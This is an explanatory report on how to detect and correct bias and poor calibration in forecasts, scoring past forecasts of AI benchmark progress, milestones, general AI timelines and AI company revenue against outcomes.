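# Correcting optimism in long-range forecasts of AI capabilities and AI company revenue

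## What optimism and poor calibration mean in a forecast

Long-range forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly concern what AI systems will be able to do by some date and what the companies that sell them will earn. People rely on these forecasts to commit large sums years ahead. Investors buy shares, firms order data centres, and governments and laboratories decide how much to spend on making the systems safe, and how soon. Forecasts of new technology and of sales have a reputation for optimism, so a prudent planner may want to lower them. This helps only if the forecaster errs on the high side, and it increases the error if the forecast is already too low.

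In this report, a forecast is optimistic if it is too high or too early, meaning that the capability arrives later or weaker than forecast, or the revenue is smaller. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, and more useful for forecasts of technology and revenue. *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism* (Tenney, Logg and Moore, 2015), for example, treats optimism as an inclination to expect the best possible outcome. Our definition doesn't depend on whether the capability is desirable. Someone who dreads powerful AI and expects it in two years has made an optimistic forecast if it takes ten.

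### Bias, overprecision and poor calibration

Three invented analysts, Ruth, Ivan and Carol, follow the same five companies. For each company's revenue next year, Ruth and Ivan each give a best guess and an 80% range, which they think has an 80% chance of containing the actual revenue.

| Company | Actual revenue ($m) | Ruth's forecast (80% range) | Ivan's forecast (80% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
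| A | 10 | 13 (9–19) | 8 (7–9) |
| B | 20 | 25 (17–36) | 25 (22–28) |
| C | 8 | 12 (9–17) | 10 (9–11) |
| D | 5 | 6 (4–9) | 4 (3.5–4.5) |
| E | 40 | 50 (35–71) | 40 (36–44) |

Ruth's fault is bias, an average error in one direction over many forecasts. The usual measure is the mean log error, where each forecast's log error is the natural logarithm of the outcome divided by the forecast. Zero means the forecast was exact, a negative number means it was too high, and a positive number means it was too low. For company A, Ruth's log error is ln(10/13) = −0.26, and her average over all five forecasts is also −0.26. Since e to the power −0.26 is 0.77, revenue typically came to 77% of her forecast. Logarithms treat doubling and halving as errors of equal size (+0.69 and −0.69), whereas percentages give +100% and −50%, which skews the average. The same formula works for the waiting time until a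 capability arrives, but there an optimistic forecast has a positive error. If the forecast was two years and the capability took four, the log error is +0.69.

Ivan's mean log error is zero because he was a fifth too low twice, a quarter too high twice and right once. His fault is overprecision, which means that his ranges are too narrow. We can measure this by the share of outcomes that fall inside the ranges, which should be about 80% for 80% ranges. Ruth's ranges contained four of the five outcomes, although all her best guesses were too high, while Ivan's contained only one.

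These two analysts' forecasts need different corrections. Multiplying Ruth's by 0.77 removes most of her error. Doing the same to Ivan's would introduce a bias they didn't have, and most of his ranges would still miss the actual outcome.

Carol instead answers a yes-or-no question about whether each company's revenue will grow. She gives each of the five a 90% chance, and three grow. Her forecasts are poorly calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. Overprecision is one form of poor calibration, found in ranges. Poor calibration can also mean that probabilities are too cautious, as when events given 60% nearly always happen.

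The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is a common way to score probabilities. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if not, and the score is the average squared difference between that number and the stated probability. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. Carol's 90% forecasts score 0.01 for each of the three companies that grew and 0.81 for each of the two that did not, an average of 0.33. Had she said 60% every time, she would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.24. The difference of 0.09 is due to her poor calibration and equals the square of the gap between 90% and 60%. But an analyst who says 60% about every company doesn't help anyone choose between them. Someone who gave 80% to the three that grew and 20% to the two that did not would score 0.04. The Brier score rewards both calibration and telling cases apart, so a good score does not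 by itself prove either.

Five forecasts is also a very small sample. An analyst whose 90% forecasts come true 90% of the time would see three or fewer successes in five about one time in twelve, so Carol may just have been unlucky. Bad luck is a less likely explanation for Ivan, because if his 80% ranges were well calibrated, the chance of one hit or none in five would be below 1%. Both calculations assume that the companies' results are independent, but those of five AI companies in the same boom would not be.

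Of these faults, overprecision has the strongest evidence. Moore and Healy's *The Trouble With Overconfidence* distinguishes several things that psychologists had called by one name, including overestimating one's own performance and being too sure of one's beliefs, which is overprecision. Much of the older research could not separate these two, because a person who is 95% sure that absinthe is a precious stone both overestimates how well she did on the question and is too certain of her answer. Researchers can separate them by asking for numerical ranges, and people's 90% ranges contain the right answer less than half the time. On easy tasks, however, people tend to underestimate how well they did. A forecaster about whom nothing else is known therefore probably gives ranges that are too narrow, but it is much less certain that the forecasts are also too high.

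### The planning fallacy and the outside view

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) gives the classic account of why plans run late. It distinguishes singular information, which describes the case at hand, from distributional information, which describes how similar cases turned out. For a forecast of a new novel's sales, singular information includes the book's author, style and plot, while distributional information includes the sales of novels in general. People rely on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable, and neglect distributional information even when they have it.

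On this account, that neglect causes the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a project will take or what it will cost. The planner thinks through the parts of the project and how each should go. A building finishes on time only if no delivery is late, no strike breaks out and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but ten independent mishaps with a 5% chance apiece leave a 40% chance of at least one, and people are bad at judging this combined risk intuitively. Adding some slack rarely suffices, because the planner starts from the original date and adjusts too little. Wishful thinking is not the whole explanation, since Kahneman and Tversky note that the error often persists where underestimates carry a penalty.

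They called this way of forecasting the "internal approach" and recommended an "external approach", which bases the forecast on how long such projects usually last. The internal approach became known as the "inside view", a term used in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, a 1993 paper by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. The external approach is now called the "outside view", and the set of similar cases it uses is the reference class. Choosing a good reference class is a separate skill.

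*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's story about his team's work on a new school curriculum in Israel. The team members privately estimated how long the work would take, and their answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. He said about 40% had never finished, and he could think of none that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. He already knew this when he made his own estimate, which was similar to everyone else's. The team took eight years, and hardly anyone used the curriculum.

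The 1977 report treats overly narrow ranges as a related failure. In the studies it reviews, outcomes typically fell outside people's 98% ranges more than 25% of the time, rather than the expected 2%. Ranges missed more often when people knew less about the subject. They missed the distance between London and Tel Aviv 15% of the time and the similar distance between New Delhi and Peking 28% of the time, even though people gave wider ranges for the second. Experts also tend to assume normal conditions without saying so. Someone forecasting a firm's revenue may leave out the possibility of war or depression, so the range covers only part of the uncertainty.

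Weather forecasters were the exception. The next day's temperature fell outside their ranges about as often as it should have, which Kahneman and Tversky attributed to repetition and prompt feedback. A person forecasting AI ten years ahead has neither. The report also describes its own corrections as suggestions that nobody had yet evaluated systematically.

### Why forecasts come out too high

Two forecasters with the same record of high forecasts may need quite different treatment, because the reasons can differ.

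The planning fallacy is a sincere error. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes an experiment in which psychology students were asked for a realistic date for finishing their theses. They took 55 days on average, 22 more than they had predicted, and nobody gained by the mistake. The remedy for such errors is the outside view, and quick feedback where the subject allows it.

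Forecasters may also shade a number on purpose to win money or approval, which is called strategic misstatement. The best evidence comes from comparing railways with roads. By Flyvbjerg's figures, rail passenger numbers averaged 51.4% below forecast, while road traffic averaged 9.5% above. Rail schemes typically compete for discretionary grants, whereas road funding tends to arrive in blocks, so a rail promoter has more to gain from an optimistic forecast. In a study of 234 projects that Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite, deliberately slanted forecasts were a stated main cause of error in 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects. The comparison is imperfect because planners build roads more often and have had more chances to learn, but inexperience does not easily explain the gap in admitted slanting.

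Better statistics will not fix a forecast that the forecaster already knows is wrong. Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend outside review, clear accountability and a financial stake for whoever makes the forecast. Britain's transport department, for instance, proposed that local authorities pay at least 10% of the cost of large schemes they put forward. A start-up's five-year revenue projection, written to attract investors, is much more like a forecast for a rail scheme than one for a road. Incentives can also push a forecast down, as when a sales manager's bonus depends on beating it.

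Some people hold a hopeful belief because they think it helps them succeed. Tenney and colleagues gave 80 online participants scenarios and asked what the person in each should believe. In one, Jane has invested in a new business and her true chance of success is 65%. Participants recommended more optimism when Jane needed motivation to work hard than when she had decisions to make. In later experiments, the researchers raised or lowered people's optimism before a test. Optimism made people persist longer, but it improved their performance less than observers had expected. So an ambitious target may have some value, though less than its defenders suppose. The sensible remedy is to set a target for the sales staff and make a separate forecast for the bank.

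Selection is the least obvious cause, because it produces optimism even when every estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer’s curse*, showed that if a decision-maker picks the option with the highest estimated value, its true value will on average fall short of that estimate, because the highest estimate is likely to be one that was too high. Their example, which the reference entry *Optimizer’s curse* reproduces, has three options with a true value of zero and unbiased estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With ten options it would average about 1.54. The same bias affects a board that picks the most promising of ten business plans, or a journalist who quotes the boldest of ten forecasters.

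Selection complicates one of Flyvbjerg's arguments. He reasons that if poor data and models caused cost overruns, the errors would average out near zero and shrink as methods improved. Over 70 years of data they did neither, so he concludes that psychology and politics explain the overruns better. But if governments approve the projects that look cheapest, the approved projects will overrun on average even if the estimators are honest and unbiased. Selection cannot explain the admitted slanting, but it may explain some of the remaining bias. The remedy is to adjust the winning estimate toward the others and to keep records of the rejected forecasts too.

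### Overconfident pessimism

Forecasters also err by expecting too little progress, or expecting it too late. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that man would not fly for fifty years, but they flew two years later. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed power from the atom as "moonshine", and reactors were producing it within two decades. *Overconfident Pessimism*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, collects these cases and argues that Wright mistook his own ignorance of how to solve the problem for evidence that the solution was far off. Forecasters who don't know how a problem will be solved should widen their range in both directions. A scientist who says that the future is unpredictable contradicts himself if he then says that some technology is certainly more than fifty years away.

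Famous blunders are weak evidence of how common overconfidence is, because the people who compile them leave out the pessimists who were right. The essay's author added a correction conceding that nobody can judge a forecaster overconfident without seeing their other predictions.

Sound reasoning can also produce forecasts that are too low. Moore and Healy model a person guessing her own quiz score from a rough impression of how it went. Because the impression is unreliable, she sensibly combines it with what she expected beforehand. If she expected 5 out of 10, scored 9, and gives the two equal weight, she will guess 7 on average, which is too low because her result was exceptional. The outside view has the same weakness. Kahneman and Tversky concede that their method will hardly ever predict an outcome beyond all earlier ones, but answer that a forecaster who tries to predict the exceptions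 will wrongly predict many others. That is a fair answer for publishers with hundreds of novels, but less reassuring for anyone concerned mainly with a single technology that may turn out to be the exception.

A company that expects too much revenue may be left with idle data centres and debts. For AI safety, predicting a capability too late can be the more dangerous error. A laboratory or government that expects a hazardous capability in eight years and meets it in three has lost five years in which to build defences, and it may not be able to make up that time. Predicting a capability too early is harmful too, because it wastes money and damages credibility. Caution therefore means assuming low revenue when lending but early capabilities when planning for safety.

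This suggests checking past forecasts against outcomes first, because without a record nobody can tell Ruth from Ivan. The outside view comes next, to provide a starting point that does not depend on the plan, followed by a range wide enough to contain the outcome as often as stated. Deciding how far to move the central estimate, and in which direction, is worthwhile only after these steps. Training forecasters and paying them for accuracy mostly improves later forecasts, not the current one. Choosing the number on which to commit money should come last, because it depends on what each kind of error would cost. A planner who lowers the forecast to be safe and then also plans on the low end of the range has adjusted for the same risk twice.

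## Checking past forecasts of AI capabilities against what happened

We can check a forecaster's record for bias only if each forecast came with a date and a rule for deciding what happened. Most such forecasts of AI capabilities concern benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems that researchers use to test AI systems. Others concern milestones, such as the year an AI system would first reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Benchmark forecasts have mostly been too low, although respondents to one large survey came close in their forecasts for 2025.

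### How to score a record

The scorer first collects every forecast the person made on the subject, including the forgettable ones, and records the date of each. Dates matter a great deal in AI because a forecast made the week before a major new model is released and one made the week after are based on different information, even if the question is the same.

The log error works for forecasts of a number, but a percentage score cannot pass 100, so a large mistake about progress near the top produces only a small log error. Suppose a benchmark score is 70%, the forecast for next year is 88%, and the result is 80%. The log error is ln(80/88) = −0.10, which looks minor, but the score rose 10 points instead of the predicted 18. For percentage scores, it is therefore worth comparing the predicted and actual gains as well as computing the log error.

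If the forecaster gave a whole distribution, the scorer finds the percentile at which the outcome fell. If the forecaster is well calibrated, about a tenth of outcomes fall below the 10th percentile, a tenth between the 10th and the 20th, and so on. If most outcomes fall above the 50th percentile, the forecasts were too low. If outcomes cluster at both ends, the ranges were too narrow.

Predicted dates are harder to check, because a milestone that hasn't happened has no date to compare. Suppose a panel in 2022 predicts ten milestones for 2027, and someone scores the panel in 2023. Any milestone reached by then came early, and the late ones can't be identified until after 2027. The panel will therefore seem to have expected progress to be too slow, even if its dates are right on average. The scorer can avoid this by using only questions whose due date has passed, or by comparing the number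 of early arrivals with the number the panel's probabilities implied, but some well-known assessments of AI forecasts do neither.

A score also needs a simple baseline for comparison, such as a forecast that nothing will change or that the recent trend will continue.

### Benchmark scores

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate prediction) or experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They could win money for accuracy and for persuading others. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely moved either group toward the other.

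By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities the two groups had given to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
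| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On all four questions, AI did better than either group had expected, and the superforecasters were further off. The olympiad question needs some caution because forecasters were predicting a year, and it could be resolved by 2025 only because the event came early. Without it, the averages are 30% and 12%, and both groups still underestimated AI.

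The same forecasters were too optimistic about two other technologies. For the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. For the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024, the superforecasters' median was 32 times the actual amount and the experts' was 60 times. Lowering their AI forecasts to correct for this optimism would have increased the error, because those forecasts were already too low.

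Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat either the no-change forecast or a simple extrapolation of the trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but not by enough to show an advantage over extrapolating the trend. The Institute points out that the simple methods were hard to beat because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly.

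The "experts" may also have known less about AI than the name suggests. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, who said he met nobody in the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning and felt that the discussion covered too many topics in too little depth. He saw only a fraction of the participants, but his account is a reason not to treat the experts' forecasts as the opinion of people who build AI systems.

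Two smaller contests had a similar result. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, recruited professional forecasters in 2021 to predict scores on MATH and MMLU, and did so again for 2023. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the forecasters' predictions were too low both times, and AI experts' were even lower. In the 2022 tournament, however, the experts came closer, so it is unclear which group's forecasts to prefer.

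The survey for 2025 had a different result. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, asked its readers to forecast the best scores any AI system would reach on five benchmarks by 31 December 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, and the survey's organisers later analysed the 421 responses. The starting scores in the table include results from o3, a model that OpenAI announced while the survey was open, wherever Epoch AI gives those results.

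| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | −0.08 |
| Cybench (hacking-competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | +0.28 |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer desktop) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +0.19 |
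| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.02 |

The mean log error is +0.09, so scores typically came out about 9% above the forecast. The mean absolute log error is 0.12, compared with 0.64 for a forecast of no change, so the respondents foresaw most of that year's very fast progress. The remaining underestimation comes from Cybench and OSWorld. The median respondent underestimated the gain on Cybench (27 points forecast, 47 actual) but overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified (16 points forecast, 9 actual).

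Epoch AI looked for causes in the explanations that some respondents gave for their forecasts. On Cybench, several had ignored the trend and reasoned from how hard the tasks looked. Many also thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores in hacking, because these would invite scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, people expected scores to climb quickly to the ceiling, because companies liked to advertise their results and would work especially hard on them. The forecast for a single system was 88%, but all the models in Epoch AI's own tests had together solved only 87% of the problems. The forecast in the scenario *AI 2027* was also too high, at 85% by mid-2025 against a best score of 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

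The outcomes are slightly uncertain. Epoch AI first recorded 66.3% for OSWorld and later raised it to 72.6%. Using the first figure, the mean log error would be +0.07. The RE-Bench result comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, and two competing models that nobody had tested on RE-Bench might have scored higher.

The median also combines forecasts made before and after the announcement of o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) reports that people who answered after the announcement were generally more bullish. The rankings in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* include 138 people who answered before it and 275 who answered after. A forecast of 40% was much bolder before the announcement than after it, so the near-perfect result on FrontierMath somewhat overstates the respondents'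 foresight.

### Measures other than benchmarks

If forecasts are too low on benchmarks and too high on everything else, a single average over both will hide the errors. This happened in a tournament that Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, commissioned in 2019 from Metaculus, a website where people publish and score forecasts. For the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023, Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, calculated the percentile at which each outcome fell in Metaculus's combined forecast.

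Prieto found no evidence of bias across all the questions combined. But benchmark scores were higher than forecast, while computing power and the number of new research papers were lower. Economic indicators, such as the stock-market value of technology companies, were slightly lower than forecast, but chance could explain the difference. A correction factor computed from all the questions would have been close to one, so it would have left the benchmark forecasts too low and the computing forecasts too high.

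The tournament also produced evidence of overprecision. Even with prize money at stake, forecasters gave ranges that were too narrow on the low side. When a forecast was too high, the outcome was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the ranges were well calibrated, it would be four times as likely to fall between the 10th and the 50th as below the 10th.

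Prieto doubts the conclusion that AI is advancing quickly on tests while the rest of the world lags behind. The computing questions relied partly on a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI. The number of papers published over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in research. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT's release or soon after.

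The AI Digest survey also included questions that weren't about benchmarks. Four were about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which the company rates the dangers of its models as low, medium, high or critical. Respondents gave the probability that each rating would rise during 2025.

| Risk area | Change in rating | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
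| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None; OpenAI dropped the category |

The Brier score over the three answered questions is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would have scored. Three questions about one company are too few to prove much, but the miss on weapons matters to anyone planning safety measures. Many respondents argued that a model was unlikely to invent a truly new threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But a model could also be rated high for giving meaningful help to a person with only basic training, and respondents underestimated how soon models would do that. The forecasts also depended on OpenAI's decisions, because the company sets the ratings and can change the scheme, as it did for persuasion.

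Forecasts of AI's social effects were too high for public concern and too low for revenue. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did. The same respondents expected about half the revenue that the leading AI companies went on to report.

### Milestones and questions that are not yet due

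In 2016 Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, including writing a high-school history essay and folding laundry. She repeated the survey in 2022 with the same wording. Alexander graded both surveys in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He judged that the 2016 researchers did remarkably well. Six milestones had come earlier than their median dates and six were late. The only large error was about the video game Angry Birds, where the researchers had been 90% sure that AI would by then beat the best human players.

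The 2022 researchers' median dates were all in 2024 or later, so no milestone could have been late when Alexander counted. His count of nine milestones early and none late makes their forecasts look very bad, but it is worthless as a measure of bias.

A better test uses the researchers' own probabilities. Eight of the nine milestones arrived before the date by which the researchers had given them a 10% chance of arriving. If the forecasts were well calibrated, only about three of all 32 milestones would ever arrive that early. Several of the eight don't really count, because AI had reached them before the survey began and the respondents may have assumed they had misread the question. Five others are harder to excuse, because ChatGPT reached them within three months of the survey and the researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years.

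Alexander's explanation is that people choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard but possible task, regardless of the current year. He calls the extreme version Platt's law, after Charles Platt's observation that forecasts of transformative AI always put it about 30 years away. Between the two surveys, the median dates would have moved six years later if every respondent did this, and not at all if everyone had a fixed date in mind and learned nothing new. The median shift was three years. On this account the 2016 panel was partly lucky, because its habitual answer of about seven years happened to fit some of the milestones. The 2022 panel was poor even at predicting the order in which AI would achieve the tasks, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between expected and actual order.

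Early scoring also affects the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and elsewhere. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. In late 2025, the panel forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

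The log error for 2026 is therefore at least ln(33/14) = +0.86, because the question cannot resolve below 33%. This is a large miss, but the test has only 15 problems, by the count in a note below the Institute's post. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, when the forecast implied about two. According to the same note, earlier models had solved three between them, and no single model had solved more than one.

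A second LEAP forecast, made between 20 April and 11 May 2026, was of the 80% time horizon, the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI system completes 80% of the time. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes estimates of this, and the highest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened, METR added an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was already above the public's year-end forecast and within 20 minutes of the experts'.

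The two early failures do not show how the panel errs on average, because a forecast for the end of 2026 can be proved wrong before then only if it is too low. Forecasts that are too high can be identified only after the year ends. Both examples suggest that the panel expects too little, and the Institute says this about the median expert's benchmark forecasts, but checking it for the whole panel requires scoring the full set of forecasts.

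Some LEAP questions will be awkward to score even when they fall due. One, discussed in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting questions. The Institute announced in July 2026 that AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on that benchmark, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). In a separate contest on Metaculus, professional forecasters led the best AI team by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points a year earlier and too small a gap to be statistically significant (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every AI system. So whether AI has caught up with human forecasters depends on the contest and on whether a tie counts.

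### Shared causes and self-selected forecasters

The four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament all depend on how quickly language models improve, so a person who misjudged that would miss all of them. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 32,000, which is too low to put down to bad luck. If the four events always happened or failed together, their joint probability would be that of the least likely one, 2.3%. For the domain experts, the same two calculations give 1 in 500 and 8.6%. Because an event with a probability of 8.6% is not very rare, the experts' four misses could be a single piece of moderately bad luck. The case for a bias is stronger for the superforecasters, but it is not conclusive.

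The records also overlap. Steinhardt's contests, the 2022 tournament and the second AI Impacts survey all cover the same surprisingly rapid progress in language models between 2021 and 2025, so they cannot show that forecasters would underestimate progress in another period.

The AI Digest survey covers a later year, and its errors were much smaller. This may be because the forecasts looked only about one year ahead and the respondents were an unusual group, rather than because forecasters had learned from their mistakes. The organisers recruited mainly through the social network X and their own newsletter. Of the 421 respondents, 73% claimed some professional or academic experience of AI, mostly of five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI suspects that hardly anyone in the world expected faster near-term progress than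 they did. This group's forecasts for benchmarks in 2025 were roughly right, which implies that a more typical expert's would have been too low. That agrees with the LEAP result on programming.

A planner should therefore look for the forecaster's own record, or at least the record of similar people. The 2022 superforecasters' errors don't justify raising a forecast by an enthusiast who already expects rapid progress. Staff of the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the AI Digest survey. They beat most others on Cybench, where progress was unexpectedly fast, and did worst on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench, where they expected too much. Raising their forecasts by the average forecaster's shortfall would have improved the ones for Cybench but worsened the ones that were already too high.

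### Forecasts of general AI

Many people care more about when general AI, a system able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, will arrive than about any benchmark. Nobody can yet measure the error in forecasts of its arrival, because there is no agreed arrival date to compare them with. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) names the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses. The 2022 tournament has a question, due to be resolved in 2030, on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that general AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

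So far, accuracy on short-range questions has not helped identify whose long-range views to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about the largest risks by 2100. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

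The oldest evidence suggests that predicted dates for general AI tend to be too early. In their 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' dates resembled both those of non-experts and those in older predictions that had already failed. On this record, a forecast of general AI in 20 years mainly reflects people's tendency to predict 20 years. The sample has a selection problem, though, because people who expect general AI to take more than two centuries have little reason to publish a date. Most of the failed predictions also came from people who had never seen anything like a modern language model.

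A more current argument that the dates are too early is that benchmarks consist of tidy tasks with clear, quick feedback. RE-Bench was designed to track the automation of AI research, but real research involves enormous bodies of code and many tasks running at once. Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize, does not expect general AI for several decades, and Epoch AI cites him as someone who accepts that benchmark progress is rapid but doubts that it brings general AI much closer. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says models are becoming impressive as fast as enthusiasts predict, but useful only as fast as sceptics predict. The planning fallacy may add to the error. On most definitions, general AI has to succeed in every occupation or nearly every one, so its arrival date depends on the slowest fields, and a forecaster who thinks mainly about programming and mathematics will tend to overlook the slower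 ones.

High revenue is some evidence against this argument, because customers are paying for something. Experts have also kept moving their forecast dates earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that one large survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than the median in the previous year's survey. The median for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. When revisions keep going in the same direction, a forecaster should anticipate the next one and make it now. The experts in LEAP also came to expect slightly more from AI. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, they raised their average rating of its impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale.

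These dates are too uncertain for small revisions to mean much. The two medians in the survey that Sarma and colleagues cite are 69 years apart, although the questions are closely related. Grace's 2016 survey had a similar gap. Researchers answered 2061 when asked about machines that could do every task, and 2138 when asked about machines that could do every occupation. LEAP's question has a further complication, because general AI will count as existing when more than half the panellists agree that it does. The Forecasting Research Institute has already had to correct its report of an earlier question framed this way, as a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP* records.

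The differences between groups of forecasters are just as large. LEAP defines general AI as a system that outperforms very good professionals at nearly all non-physical work for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gives this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it does, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Half of the AI Digest's respondents expected machines to do everything, apparently including physical work, better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median date is 20 years earlier for a harder achievement, and no track record yet shows which group is closer.

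## Checking past forecasts of AI company revenue against what happened

Outside forecasters underestimated AI companies' 2025 revenue, and Anthropic set its 2026 target too low. OpenAI missed at least two internal revenue targets in 2026 but probably reached its full-year target of $30 billion. Checking these forecasts first requires making the numbers comparable, because AI companies count revenue in several ways and news reports often mix them.

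### Booked and annualized revenue

Booked revenue is what a company earned over a stated period under accounting rules. Annualized revenue, or run rate, is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, for example, a run rate of $65 billion means Anthropic was selling about $5.4 billion a month.

A fast-growing company's run rate can be far above the revenue it books over the year. Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to the investment firm InterCapital, but the company booked $4.6 billion over that year. A forecast of "$6 billion in 2025" would have been too low if it meant run rate and too high if it meant booked revenue.

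The gap between run rate and booked revenue depends on how fast the company grows. Suppose a company's run rate doubles from $50 billion to $100 billion during a year, rising by the same percentage each month. Its booked revenue for the year is then (100 − 50)/ln 2, or about $72 billion, even though it may be described as a "$100 billion company" by the end of the year.

Accounting rules do not define a run rate, so each company chooses its own method. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* points out that some annualize recent revenue and others recent bookings. Companies typically multiply one month's sales by twelve, so critics call the measure imprecise or even misleading, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. OpenAI adds the revenue from its active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, as a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan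 Times explains. Customers who pay by usage can switch to a rival's model within weeks, so sales may not stay at a strong month's level for a year.

### Gross and net booking

Companies also differ in how they count sales made through cloud providers such as Amazon and Google. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic can use gross booking, which records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI uses net booking for some of these sales, recording only its own share. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that both methods comply with US accounting rules. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor Mills cites, says the choice depends on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product.

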